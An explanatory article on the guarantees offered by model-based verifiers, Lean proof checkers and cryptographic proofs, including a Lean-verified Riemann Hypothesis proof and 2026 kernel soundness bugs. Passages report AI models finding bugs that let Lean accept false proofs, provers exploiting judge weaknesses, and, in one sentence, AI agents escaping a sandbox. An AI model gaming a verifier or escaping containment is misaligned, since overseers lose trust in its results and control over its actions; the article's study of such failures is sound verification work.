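# What guarantees model-based verifiers can give, compared with formal and cryptographic proofs

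## Verifiers, errors and guarantees

A verifier is a procedure that takes a claim, with or without supporting material, and accepts or rejects it. Mathematics and computer science have long had verifiers. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is software in which people write statements and proofs in a form that a machine can check step by step. A cryptographic proof is a protocol in which one party convinces another of a claim by passing a mathematical test, often without revealing why the claim is true. Model-based verifiers, which came into use in the last few years, base their decisions on a trained model, usually a language model that reads an answer and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use them to grade answers, pick the best of several candidate programs, and supply the reward signal for training other models.

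Model-based verifiers are attractive because they accept inputs that a proof assistant cannot read, such as essays, diagnoses and half-finished proofs. It is harder to say what their verdicts guarantee. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a conference organiser who must decide whether a schedule is free of conflicts, given fixed records of what each speaker and room requires. Suppose a language model produced the schedule along with a claim that it has no conflicts, and the organiser passes it to three verifiers.

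A judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade another system's output, reads the schedule and returns 0.97. A proof checker takes the schedule and a formal proof that it meets a formally written list of requirements, and accepts. The organiser might want the third verifier, a cryptographic protocol, if the speakers' other appointments are private. The schedule's author commits to a sealed version of the schedule and answers random challenges about its contents, and the protocol accepts.

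The organiser has three favourable verdicts. If the proof checker works and the list of requirements is right, the schedule meets the requirements. If the protocol works, either there is no conflict or the author passed the check by luck, and the protocol's designer calculated the probability of that beforehand. The third verdict, 0.97, could mean several things, and the organiser can't tell which from the number alone.

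### Provers, certificates and errors

The prover produces the answer or argument that the verifier checks. Here the prover is a language model, but it could also be a student, a search program or a fraudster.

Some claims come with a certificate, a finite object that anyone can check to confirm the claim without trusting its author. A conflict-free schedule is a certificate for the claim that the talks fit into the rooms and hours available. Computer scientists use this property to define a large class of problems called NP. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a yes-or-no problem as being in NP when there is a fast checking procedure V such that the answer for an input x is yes exactly when some reasonably short certificate w makes V(x, w) accept. Finding a certificate may take years, but checking it is quick, and the result doesn't depend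 on who found it or how. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) likewise points out that a deductive check settles whether an AI-written proof is valid, even if it began as a statistical model's guess.

A verifier errs when it accepts a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejects a correct one (a false negative). People quantify these errors in two ways that are easy to confuse.

One way is to count over a population of answers. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, so these last two add up to 100%. None of them is the figure that a user most often wants, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct (statisticians call it precision). Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, keep the two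 directions apart as Pr[correct | accepted] and Pr[accepted | correct]. The gap between them can be enormous. Take an invented judge with a sensitivity of 97% and a false positive rate of 27%, and give it two batches of a thousand answers:

| | Easy batch (900 correct, 100 wrong) | Hard batch (100 correct, 900 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 873 | 97 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27 | 243 |
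| Verdicts that are right (accuracy) | 94.6% | 75.4% |
| Accepted answers that are correct (precision) | 97.0% | 28.5% |

Both columns describe the same judge. When it approves an answer, that answer is correct 97% of the time on easy problems, but less than a third as often on hard ones. The result on easy problems makes the judge look good even though it accepts a quarter of all wrong answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) examines the false positive rate separately because accuracy can mask leniency when the mix of right and wrong answers shifts.

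The other way comes from the theory of interactive proofs, and it involves no population at all. Shu and colleagues give the standard definitions:

- Completeness: there exists a prover such that, for every true claim, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: for every prover and every false claim, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε_s.

The soundness error is the smallest ε_s for which the second line holds. It is the greatest probability, over the verifier's random choices, that any prover gets a false claim accepted. The definition allows values up to 1/3 because repeating the protocol reduces the error. The protocols in Shu and colleagues' benchmark have a soundness error below 2⁻²³, about one in 8.4 million.

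Completeness requires only that one capable prover exist, while soundness must hold against every prover, including one who has studied the verifier and wants to fool it. A proof system can therefore reject a true claim because the prover argued it badly, without violating either condition. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) applies this asymmetry to a language model that writes proofs for Rocq. The model finds an acceptable proof of a true statement with some probability p, which may be small, but for a false statement the probability is 0 because the checker would reject whatever the model wrote. Failure to get a proof accepted is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false.

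A verifier can have a false positive rate near 0 and a soundness error of 1. Suppose a judge always gives the same verdict on the same input and wrongly accepts one bad answer in a thousand. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, but its soundness error is 1 because a prover who knows one of those accepted bad answers can submit it and succeed every time.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) requires completeness and soundness of a trained verifier whose output, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Completeness requires an output of 1 whenever the prover's solution is correct, and soundness requires an output of 0 on every incorrect solution that anyone could write. Soundness is a clear target, but training can only lower the score on incorrect solutions that appear in training. Sedoc and colleagues state that the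 formal guarantees do not transfer to off-the-shelf language models that play prover and verifier.

### The main model-based verifiers

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade an answer, sometimes with a reference solution, without further training for the task. A reward model is a language model trained to give an answer a single score. It learns either from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other or from answers labelled correct and incorrect. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an ordinary (outcome) reward model scores the end result. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduced the generative verifier, a model trained to write out its reasoning about a solution and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct.

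The distinction between reward models and judges is loose. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, classify judges as reward models that produce a written critique. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) groups reward models and judges as "weak verifiers", models whose accuracy is imperfect but better than chance.

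### What "97%" can mean

The judge's 0.97 may be a raw score, a model output that nobody has compared with outcomes. Its meaning then depends on the arithmetic that produced it.

A prompted judge's score can be a position on a grading scale. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for a grade from 1 (incorrect) to 20 (correct), with 10 as borderline. An ordinary judge reports the single most probable grade. Kwok and colleagues instead average the grades, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, 0.97 is an average grade of about 19.4 out of 20, which is a high grade but not a probability of correctness.

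A single score, such as 0.97, means even less when it comes from a reward model trained on pairs of answers. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. Adding a constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so only the differences between scores can be interpreted.

A reward model trained on labelled solutions is meant to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, but that estimate depends on the proportion of correct solutions in the training data. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues train theirs on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Even if the model fit perfectly, a score of 0.97 would be right for a population in which half the solutions are correct. Where only one in ten is correct, the same evidence supports a probability of about 78%, by Bayes'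 rule. The fit is also imperfect. In one example they print, a solution to a word problem about streaming subscriptions overlooks the word "each" and gets the total wrong, but receives a score of 0.999. The generative verifier's score is the probability that the next word is "Yes", averaged over several written-out checks of the same solution.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) treats each step's score as the probability that the step is correct given that the earlier ones are, and multiplies the step scores to get the score of the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.997 each give a solution score of 0.97, while ten steps at 0.97 each give 0.74, so it matters whether a reported figure is for a step or for the whole solution.

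A calibrated frequency is a stronger claim. It means that someone has collected answers whose correctness is known and found that, of those scored around 0.97, about 97% were correct. For answers like the ones collected, the score therefore estimates how often they are correct.

The 97% may instead be a rate of agreement, meaning that the judge and human raters gave the same verdict on 97% of cases. If the raters share a blind spot with the judge, measuring agreement will not reveal it. And if 97% of the answers are correct, even a judge that accepts everything will agree with perfectly accurate raters 97% of the time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists agreement with people, ability to tell true from false, and usefulness inside a larger system as separate things to test in a judge.

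Finally, 97% may mean that the verifier rejects any false claim with probability at least 97%, whatever the prover does. This is a soundness error of 3%, which does not make an accepted claim 97% likely to be true. If cheats submit a thousand false claims for every ten true ones, the verifier may accept up to thirty of the false ones on average, and three-quarters of the accepted claims may be false. With a soundness error of 2⁻²³, it would almost certainly reject all thousand false claims.

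### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

The differences so far come down to four questions that apply to any verifier.

1. Is the guarantee about this one answer, or is it an average over many?
2. Does it hold for every prover, or only for the provers that someone sampled?
3. Where does the probability come from: the verifier's own coin flips, the sampling of test cases, or a model's stated confidence?
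4. What has to be trusted?

Every percentage in the table above is an average, so the errors behind it may all fall on one kind of task. If the judge fails only on schedules that span two time zones, it is useless to an organiser with such a schedule, despite its excellent reported figure. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc object that the average performance of model-based checkers can hide systematic failures. The bound they prove for their own protocol applies to each false claim separately, with no averaging over tasks.

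The question about provers matters because provers change. A false positive rate measured on one model's answers reflects that model's mistakes, and a newer model makes different ones. A prover that gains from acceptance may also search for the judge's weaknesses, such as the known tendency to favour an answer for its length or position. Cryptographers define soundness separately for different kinds of prover. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which concerns evidence that a provider ran the model it advertises, defines one notion of soundness for a provider who runs a different model and honestly hands over the record, and a stronger one for an adversary who may fabricate any record. A test that meets the weaker notion may fail the stronger one, but any test that meets the stronger also meets the weaker, because an adversary could submit an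 honest record.

In the schedule example, the probability comes from the organiser's random choice. Suppose the schedule must satisfy 200 requirements and the organiser checks one, picked uniformly at random. If there is a conflict anywhere, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/200. This guarantee is weak, but it holds for every conflicting schedule and every author, and it needs no data about past schedules. It does require that the author cannot learn the choice in advance and that the organiser carries out the check correctly.

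A calibrated frequency is estimated from a sample, so it applies to new cases only if they resemble the sampled ones. A model's stated confidence has no such support until someone tests it. A proof checker's verdict involves no probability. According to Kang and Kim, a statement either has a derivation or lacks one, and assurance has no degrees. One can still doubt whether the checker itself works correctly.

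That doubt falls under the fourth question, which concerns the trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for an accepted claim to be true. For a proof checker, this includes the small program that checks the steps, the axioms, the definitions and the hardware. For a cryptographic proof, it usually includes an assumption that some computation is too hard for the prover. For a judge with a measured error rate, it includes the labels used to measure that rate and the assumption that the present case resembles the test cases.

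Adding a second language model does not necessarily make a judge's verdict more reliable. Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that another model's answer is external to the system under test but not independent of it, because the two may err for the same reasons. Yin also asks who wrote the specification, the formal statement of what the schedule, program or theorem must satisfy. If the organiser's list omits the ten minutes speakers need to walk between buildings, the proof checker will accept a schedule that nobody can follow, even though the checker is working correctly.

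## How a proof checker certifies a theorem

Lean puts every theorem through the same stages, whether the proof takes one line or 17 million. The author writes source text, Lean expands it into a fully explicit proof, and the kernel, Lean's small core program, checks that proof step by step. Anyone who doubts the result can list the axioms it depends on, compare the theorem with an independently written statement of it, and run the proof through other checkers.

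### From source text to a checked proof

Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, gives a complete theorem in one line:

```
theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The theorem is named `demo_honest`. Its statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and its proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself.

The line omits many details, such as whether 2 is a natural or a real number and which operation the plus sign stands for. A part of Lean called the elaborator fills them in. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes it as an enormous, extensible layer that translates what a person or machine wrote, including shortcuts, into a minimal theory. In longer proofs the author mostly writes tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases", and the elaborator runs them and records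 the steps they produce. The result is a proof term, an expression with every inference written out.

The kernel then checks the term. Lean's logic treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so `rfl` relates to "2 + 2 = 4" roughly as the number 3 relates to "natural number". The kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. Since `rfl` proves anything of the form a = a, the kernel must confirm that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same object once it has unfolded the definitions. Natural numbers start from 0 and a successor operation S, where S(n) is the number after n, so 4 is S(S(S(S(0)))). Addition has two defining rules, n + 0 = n and n + S(m) = S(n + m). Applying them gives

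2 + 2 = 2 + S(S(0)) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(S(S(S(0)))),

and the two sides match. If the author had written 5, the right-hand side would have had one S too many and the kernel would have rejected the proof. For speed, the real kernel does such sums with an arithmetic library, which is then one more thing to trust.

A proof may also use axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. For the theorem above, the list is empty. Much of mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms: that two statements are equal if each implies the other, that one can pick a member from any collection known to be non-empty, and that related objects become equal when a construction groups them together. The list matters because an author can add any axiom, even "2 + 2 = 5", and the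 kernel will accept whatever follows from it. The list also shows whether a theorem relies on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

Sonny built seven tiny Lean files, and Lean reports a successful build for all of them, although six are flawed. Five of the flawed files appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the sixth appears to prove that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms each proof uses exposes two of the six. A third skipped the kernel's check, and running the kernel on it exposes the flaw. The other three pass every automatic check, including one by a separately written checker, and only someone who reads the statement and its definitions will notice the trick.

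As with any certificate, who or what wrote the proof doesn't matter. The kernel receives only a statement and a term, so it is unaffected by the length, fluency and confident tone that can sway a judge.

How one should run the check depends on whether one trusts the author. Lean source can contain programs that run during elaboration, and a malicious program could tamper with a kernel running in the same process. Careful verifiers therefore export the finished proof to a plain data file, which the checkers read without running any of the author's code.

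The kernel may have accepted a different theorem from the one its name suggests, because a large library defines its own terms and may alter the standard definitions. To rule this out, someone other than the author writes a short challenge file that imports only a trusted library, states the theorem, and puts `sorry` in place of the proof. A tool called comparator then checks that the author's library proves exactly this statement, using the same definitions and only the permitted axioms. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the theorem.

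### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, turned these checks into four questions in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which he posted on his project's blog on 12 November. A month earlier OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code. Buzzard describes two opposite reactions to the release. Some people assume that a paper with Lean code must be correct. Others think the code tells them little, because Lean's kernel has had a bug and AI systems look for ways to cheat. He thinks the code carries an important signal, but only after someone has asked:

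1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet worked through all four, although Buzzard had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

AI-written proofs can be so large that compiling them is difficult. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines of code. He put the code in a sandbox in case it deleted his files, and his machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anyone can check a formal proof in principle, but checking one this large takes a machine like that.

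### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, eight days after Buzzard's post, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, the company's language model. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, he published a four-page note and the Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 modules (Lean source files).

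The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s). For suitable complex numbers s, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except s = 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every other zero has real part 1/2. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a definition of this hypothesis. Under that definition, every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 must have real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or equals −2(n + 1) for some natural number n.

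A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered Buzzard's four questions in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On the first, they point out that the formal statement is Mathlib's own, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. On the second, dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's library and obtained the same export file. On the third, the community wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the library proves the statement in that file. On the fourth, several checkers accepted the exported proof, including the official kernel and third-party programs written in other languages.

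In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) published a log of the checks he ran at MIT with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The table shows the main checks as of the evening of the release. Nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean are proof checkers separate from the official Lean kernel.

| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | Finished at 16:43 UTC |
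| Replay every module through the official kernel | No rejections | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| Nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| Con-leche, on the exported proof | Accepted (1,468,418 declarations) | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| Con-leche, comparing the theorems with the challenge file | All five match | Finished at 21:19 UTC |
| Lean4lean, module by module | Accepted | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
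| Official kernel, on the exported proof | No verdict yet | Still running at 22:05 UTC, on one thread |

Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, and that the 8,322 Mathlib files match the official copies byte for byte. An altered Mathlib could have changed the meaning of the hypothesis. An Anthropic product helped to check an Anthropic proof, which is a reasonable cause for concern. Sutherland published the files with their digital fingerprints and the commands for repeating the checks, so readers don't have to trust the log. The unpacked export takes up 61.6 gigabytes, and a full repeat needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory.

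Lean4lean at first hit its default step limit on five modules, but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. An older copy of con-leche and a related checker named con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Neither result is evidence against the proof. A checker that cannot finish checking a valid proof is incomplete, but this does not make it unsound. By the next day, con-ron and the official kernel had also accepted the export.

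The communities certify that the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct. Alpöge's library also proves the analogous claim for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function, and Sutherland's checks cover that claim. The generalised hypothesis for wider classes of functions remains open.

It is less settled whether the proof will earn the million-dollar prize that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for a solution. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication. It reported in early December that the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. By then, no journal had published a complete account that people could read. The institute's president,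 Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic and told the BBC that the rules date from a "pre-AI era".

The certificate does not explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true, so mathematicians also want an account they can follow. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields Medal winner, was "super excited" by the solution but noted that no human yet fully understands it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and does not yet follow all the arguments. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has repeated the computer checks, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that he has released a draft explaining the methods to other mathematicians.

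Human refereeing, the older way to settle such a claim, could leave considerable doubt. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka, a panel of twelve referees declared itself 99% certain after four years, and Hales spent more than eleven further years on a version that a machine could check. Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong with the Riemann proof at about zero, but this is one expert's opinion and depends on the checkers being right.

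### Bugs in the checkers

Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that for many years people found very few bugs that could make Lean accept a false theorem. He thinks two things changed in 2026: AI models became very good at finding bugs, and as they began to write more and longer proofs, people wondered whether a model might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner works at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, and wrote con-leche with Claude's help.

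The first of the summer's fixes came on 22 July, after Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug that could let Lean's kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, play down the danger because only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool the notes recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

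A more serious case followed within days. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, with no `sorry` in it. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda. According to Leonardo de Moura's (2026) *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof on 28 July to a short proof of False, the statement that is never true and from which everything follows, and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix one hour later and released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warns that this bug, unlike Hulin's, worked even against comparator.

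Nanoda had a different bug from the one in the official kernel. Its developer had fixed it a week before the Lean report, and the disproof used both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that his AI model had seen the nanoda report. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code from the kernel.

Once people started looking for bugs, they found more. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists several further fixes, including one for another bug that could have fooled comparator when no outside checker was used. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find a flaw in a text-handling function outside the kernel, then used that flaw to make Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked.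 On 14 September, the developers fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported after using the company's internal models. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, two were in the kernel and the third was in the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while the kernel works. Breitner also mentions bugs in other proof assistants in the same period.

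This record matters for the Riemann proof because Sutherland compiled the library with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the flaw Trail of Bits found. A clean build alone would therefore have been weak evidence against deliberate cheating. The later checks of the exported file by other kernels strengthen that evidence a great deal.

The record looks worse when measured by worst-case error than by error on ordinary proofs. Any one of these kernel bugs makes the soundness error 1, but the same kernel may never make a mistake on ordinary proofs. De Moura notes that only specially constructed input could reach the Collatz bug, since Lean's usual front end catches the offending term. The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 make a similar point about Selsam's three bugs. A model judge, by contrast, also accepts wrong answers from people who are not trying to fool it.

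That is less reassuring if the prover is an AI system under pressure to get its proofs accepted. Breitner regards this worry as theoretical so far. He has seen no agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, though he has seen publicity stunts made to look that way. But he is relying on the absence of known cases, and in the AI-assisted searches of July to September, capable models found such bugs when people directed them to.

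### Many checkers, and checkers with proofs

One response to possible kernel bugs is to use several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason, which is that the kernel has versions in several programming languages and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. A public collection, the Lean Kernel Arena, now has 36 checkers. De Moura, Lean's creator, announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean 4.35.0 includes four additional kernels, for anyone who wants all of them to agree, and a command that exports a proof and rechecks it in a sandbox.

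Lawrence Paulson, a long-time developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that this achieves much. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and in the Collatz case nanoda missed the error too. He compares storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it won't start either when the first car breaks down. He prefers an older design in which the programming language itself prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem. Such a proof assistant doesn't need to keep proof objects for others to check, and Paulson thinks the systems that do keep them also put too much into their kernels.

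De Moura draws the opposite conclusion from the Collatz case, since the disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs and an up-to-date nanoda would have blocked it. The September release gave him better evidence than he had in July. An OpenAI agent produced two exploits from one of Selsam's three bugs, and nanoda caught both. But nanoda accepted the bogus proof based on another of those bugs, though lean4lean is thought to reject that proof. So extra checkers do catch errors, but no single one catches them all. Two checkers that each fail once in a thousand times would fail together once in a million only if their failures were independent. A prover who knows a bug in each checker can try to build one proof that exploits both.

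A stronger response is to prove the checker correct. Mario Carneiro has been working towards this for years with lean4lean. When the Collatz bug appeared, his consistency proof did not yet cover the relevant kind of definition, and de Moura expects that finishing that part would have exposed the bug. Breitner did not want to wait, so at the end of July he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

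Con-leche is a proof checker with a proof, done once in advance, that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. In the model, every type is interpreted as a set and every term of that type as a member of the set. The statement False corresponds to the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False, because that proof would have to correspond to a member of the empty set. The result covers the checker's program and also the logic it implements, which some people had worried about. The guarantee does not slow checking down. On Mathlib, con-leche executes about 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

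However, the theorem is about con-leche's Lean source code, while a computer runs the compiled version with the support of a runtime. The compiler or the runtime could contain a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into con-ron, a program in the Rust programming language, and used a tool for verifying Rust programs to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. A false theorem accepted by both checkers would probably require faults in two unrelated compilers or runtimes, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

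This appears circular, because the official Lean kernel, whose bugs prompted the work, checked the proof that con-leche is correct. The circularity would matter only if that proof contained an error that a kernel bug let through. A small risk of this remains, though the bugs found so far needed special input and anyone can run the proof through other checkers. A hardware fault could also affect a single run, but that risk is hard to take seriously for the Riemann proof, which has been checked in many separate runs.

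### Why consistency remains an assumption

Con-leche's guarantee also assumes that the set theory used to build its models is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from the axioms. If one did, the argument about the empty set would fail, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement and its opposite.

More work on the checker cannot remove this condition. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic and a program could list its axioms. Lean's logic is such a theory, so if it is consistent, it cannot prove, without further assumptions, that no derivation in it ever reaches False. An inconsistent logic can prove anything, including its own consistency, so finding such a proof would show that Lean's logic is inconsistent.

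Breitner's proof avoids the obstacle by showing only that if the set theory is consistent, con-leche never accepts a proof of False. One could prove the set theory consistent in a stronger theory, but then the stronger theory's consistency would be in question. At some point people have to accept a theory on other grounds. They accept set theory because its axioms seem right to most people who have studied them, and because a century of heavy use has not turned up a contradiction.

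## Claims settled by one example and claims about every case

One derivation of False would show that set theory is inconsistent. Examples can't establish its consistency, because that is a claim about every possible derivation, and in a century of use people have tried only some of them.

"This theorem has a proof" and "this program has a bug" are existence claims, which one example can settle. A proof that passes the checker establishes the first, and an input on which the program fails establishes the second. "No input breaks this program" is a universal claim. One failing input refutes it, but passing tests alone establish it only if they cover every input.

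Logicians call the two forms Σ₁ and Π₁. Both start from a check R(a, w) that a program can always finish, where a is a problem and w is a candidate answer. A Σ₁ claim has the form "some w passes the check", and any w that passes is called a witness. A Π₁ claim has the form "every w passes" or, equivalently, "every w fails", because reversing the check turns one into the other. Kang and Kim explain that the letters come from an old notation that treated "some" as a sum over all cases and "every" as a product. The certificates in the definition of NP are witnesses that must also be short and quick to check.

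Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π₁ claim. A computer can test any even number by trying all pairs of smaller primes, and one failure would refute the conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis can also be put in Π₁ form, so checking finitely many zeros would not have proved it. But the claim that the hypothesis has a Lean proof is Σ₁, and the 17 million lines of code are its witness.

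### Why a clean record is not enough

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a small table of rules and reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The claim that a particular machine eventually halts is Σ₁, because the run up to the halt is a witness, and the claim that it never halts is Π₁. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) establishes the largest number of steps that a machine with five states and two symbols can take before it halts, starting from a blank tape. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found such a machine that halts at step 47,176,870. Its first 47,176,869 steps contain no halt, so even a run that long does not prove that a machine never halts.

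That one run proved that the maximum is at least 47,176,870. It took another 35 years to prove that no machine that halts runs longer. The proof, written in the proof assistant Rocq (then called Coq), shows that each of 181,385,789 machines either halts within that many steps or never halts. Simulation alone could not have shown this, because one of the machines runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop.

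Olympiad problems that ask for a maximum require both an example that reaches it and an argument that nothing exceeds it. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of such combinatorics problems, uses a program to check the objects that models construct, but warns that a valid object does not guarantee a complete proof.

Testing can settle a universal claim if the tests cover every case. The conference organiser with 200 requirements can check all 200, and *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes the same exception for any function with finitely many inputs. But the number of cases soon becomes too large. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, about 18 quadrillion, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take over 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only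 a tiny fraction of those multiplications, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so its users need all of them to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none.

Kang and Kim treat the safety of a real system as a Π₁ claim. Real computers have finite memory, so someone could in principle check every state a program can reach, but a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, which can be too many to check in practice. Kang and Kim give an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox by a path that the company's tests had not covered.

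### What a better proposer changes

In a preprint from November 2026, Kang and Kim argue that pairing a language model with a proof checker would not overcome this difficulty, however good the model is. They consider a statistical proposer, such as a language model, that generates candidates one at a time, and a deductive checker that tests each one. The pair returns "yes" as soon as a candidate passes, or "no" if none has passed when the budget runs out.

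Every "yes" is correct because a witness comes with it, so the pair's only possible mistake is a "no" on a problem that does have an answer. Kang and Kim prove that the pair makes this mistake on infinitely many problems whenever the question is undecidable, meaning that no program answers it correctly in every case. Their proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the pair wrongly answers "no" on only finitely many problems.
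2. A finite table could then list all of those problems.
3. Build a new program that answers "yes" to any problem in the table and otherwise repeats the pair's answer.
4. The new program always finishes, because looking something up in a finite table and searching within a budget both finish. It is also always right, because the table corrects every wrong "no" and the pair's "yes" was never wrong.
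5. The new program therefore decides an undecidable question, which is impossible. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

If the list of problems is finite, some program contains it as a table. That program's existence is enough for the contradiction, even if nobody knows which problems belong in the table.

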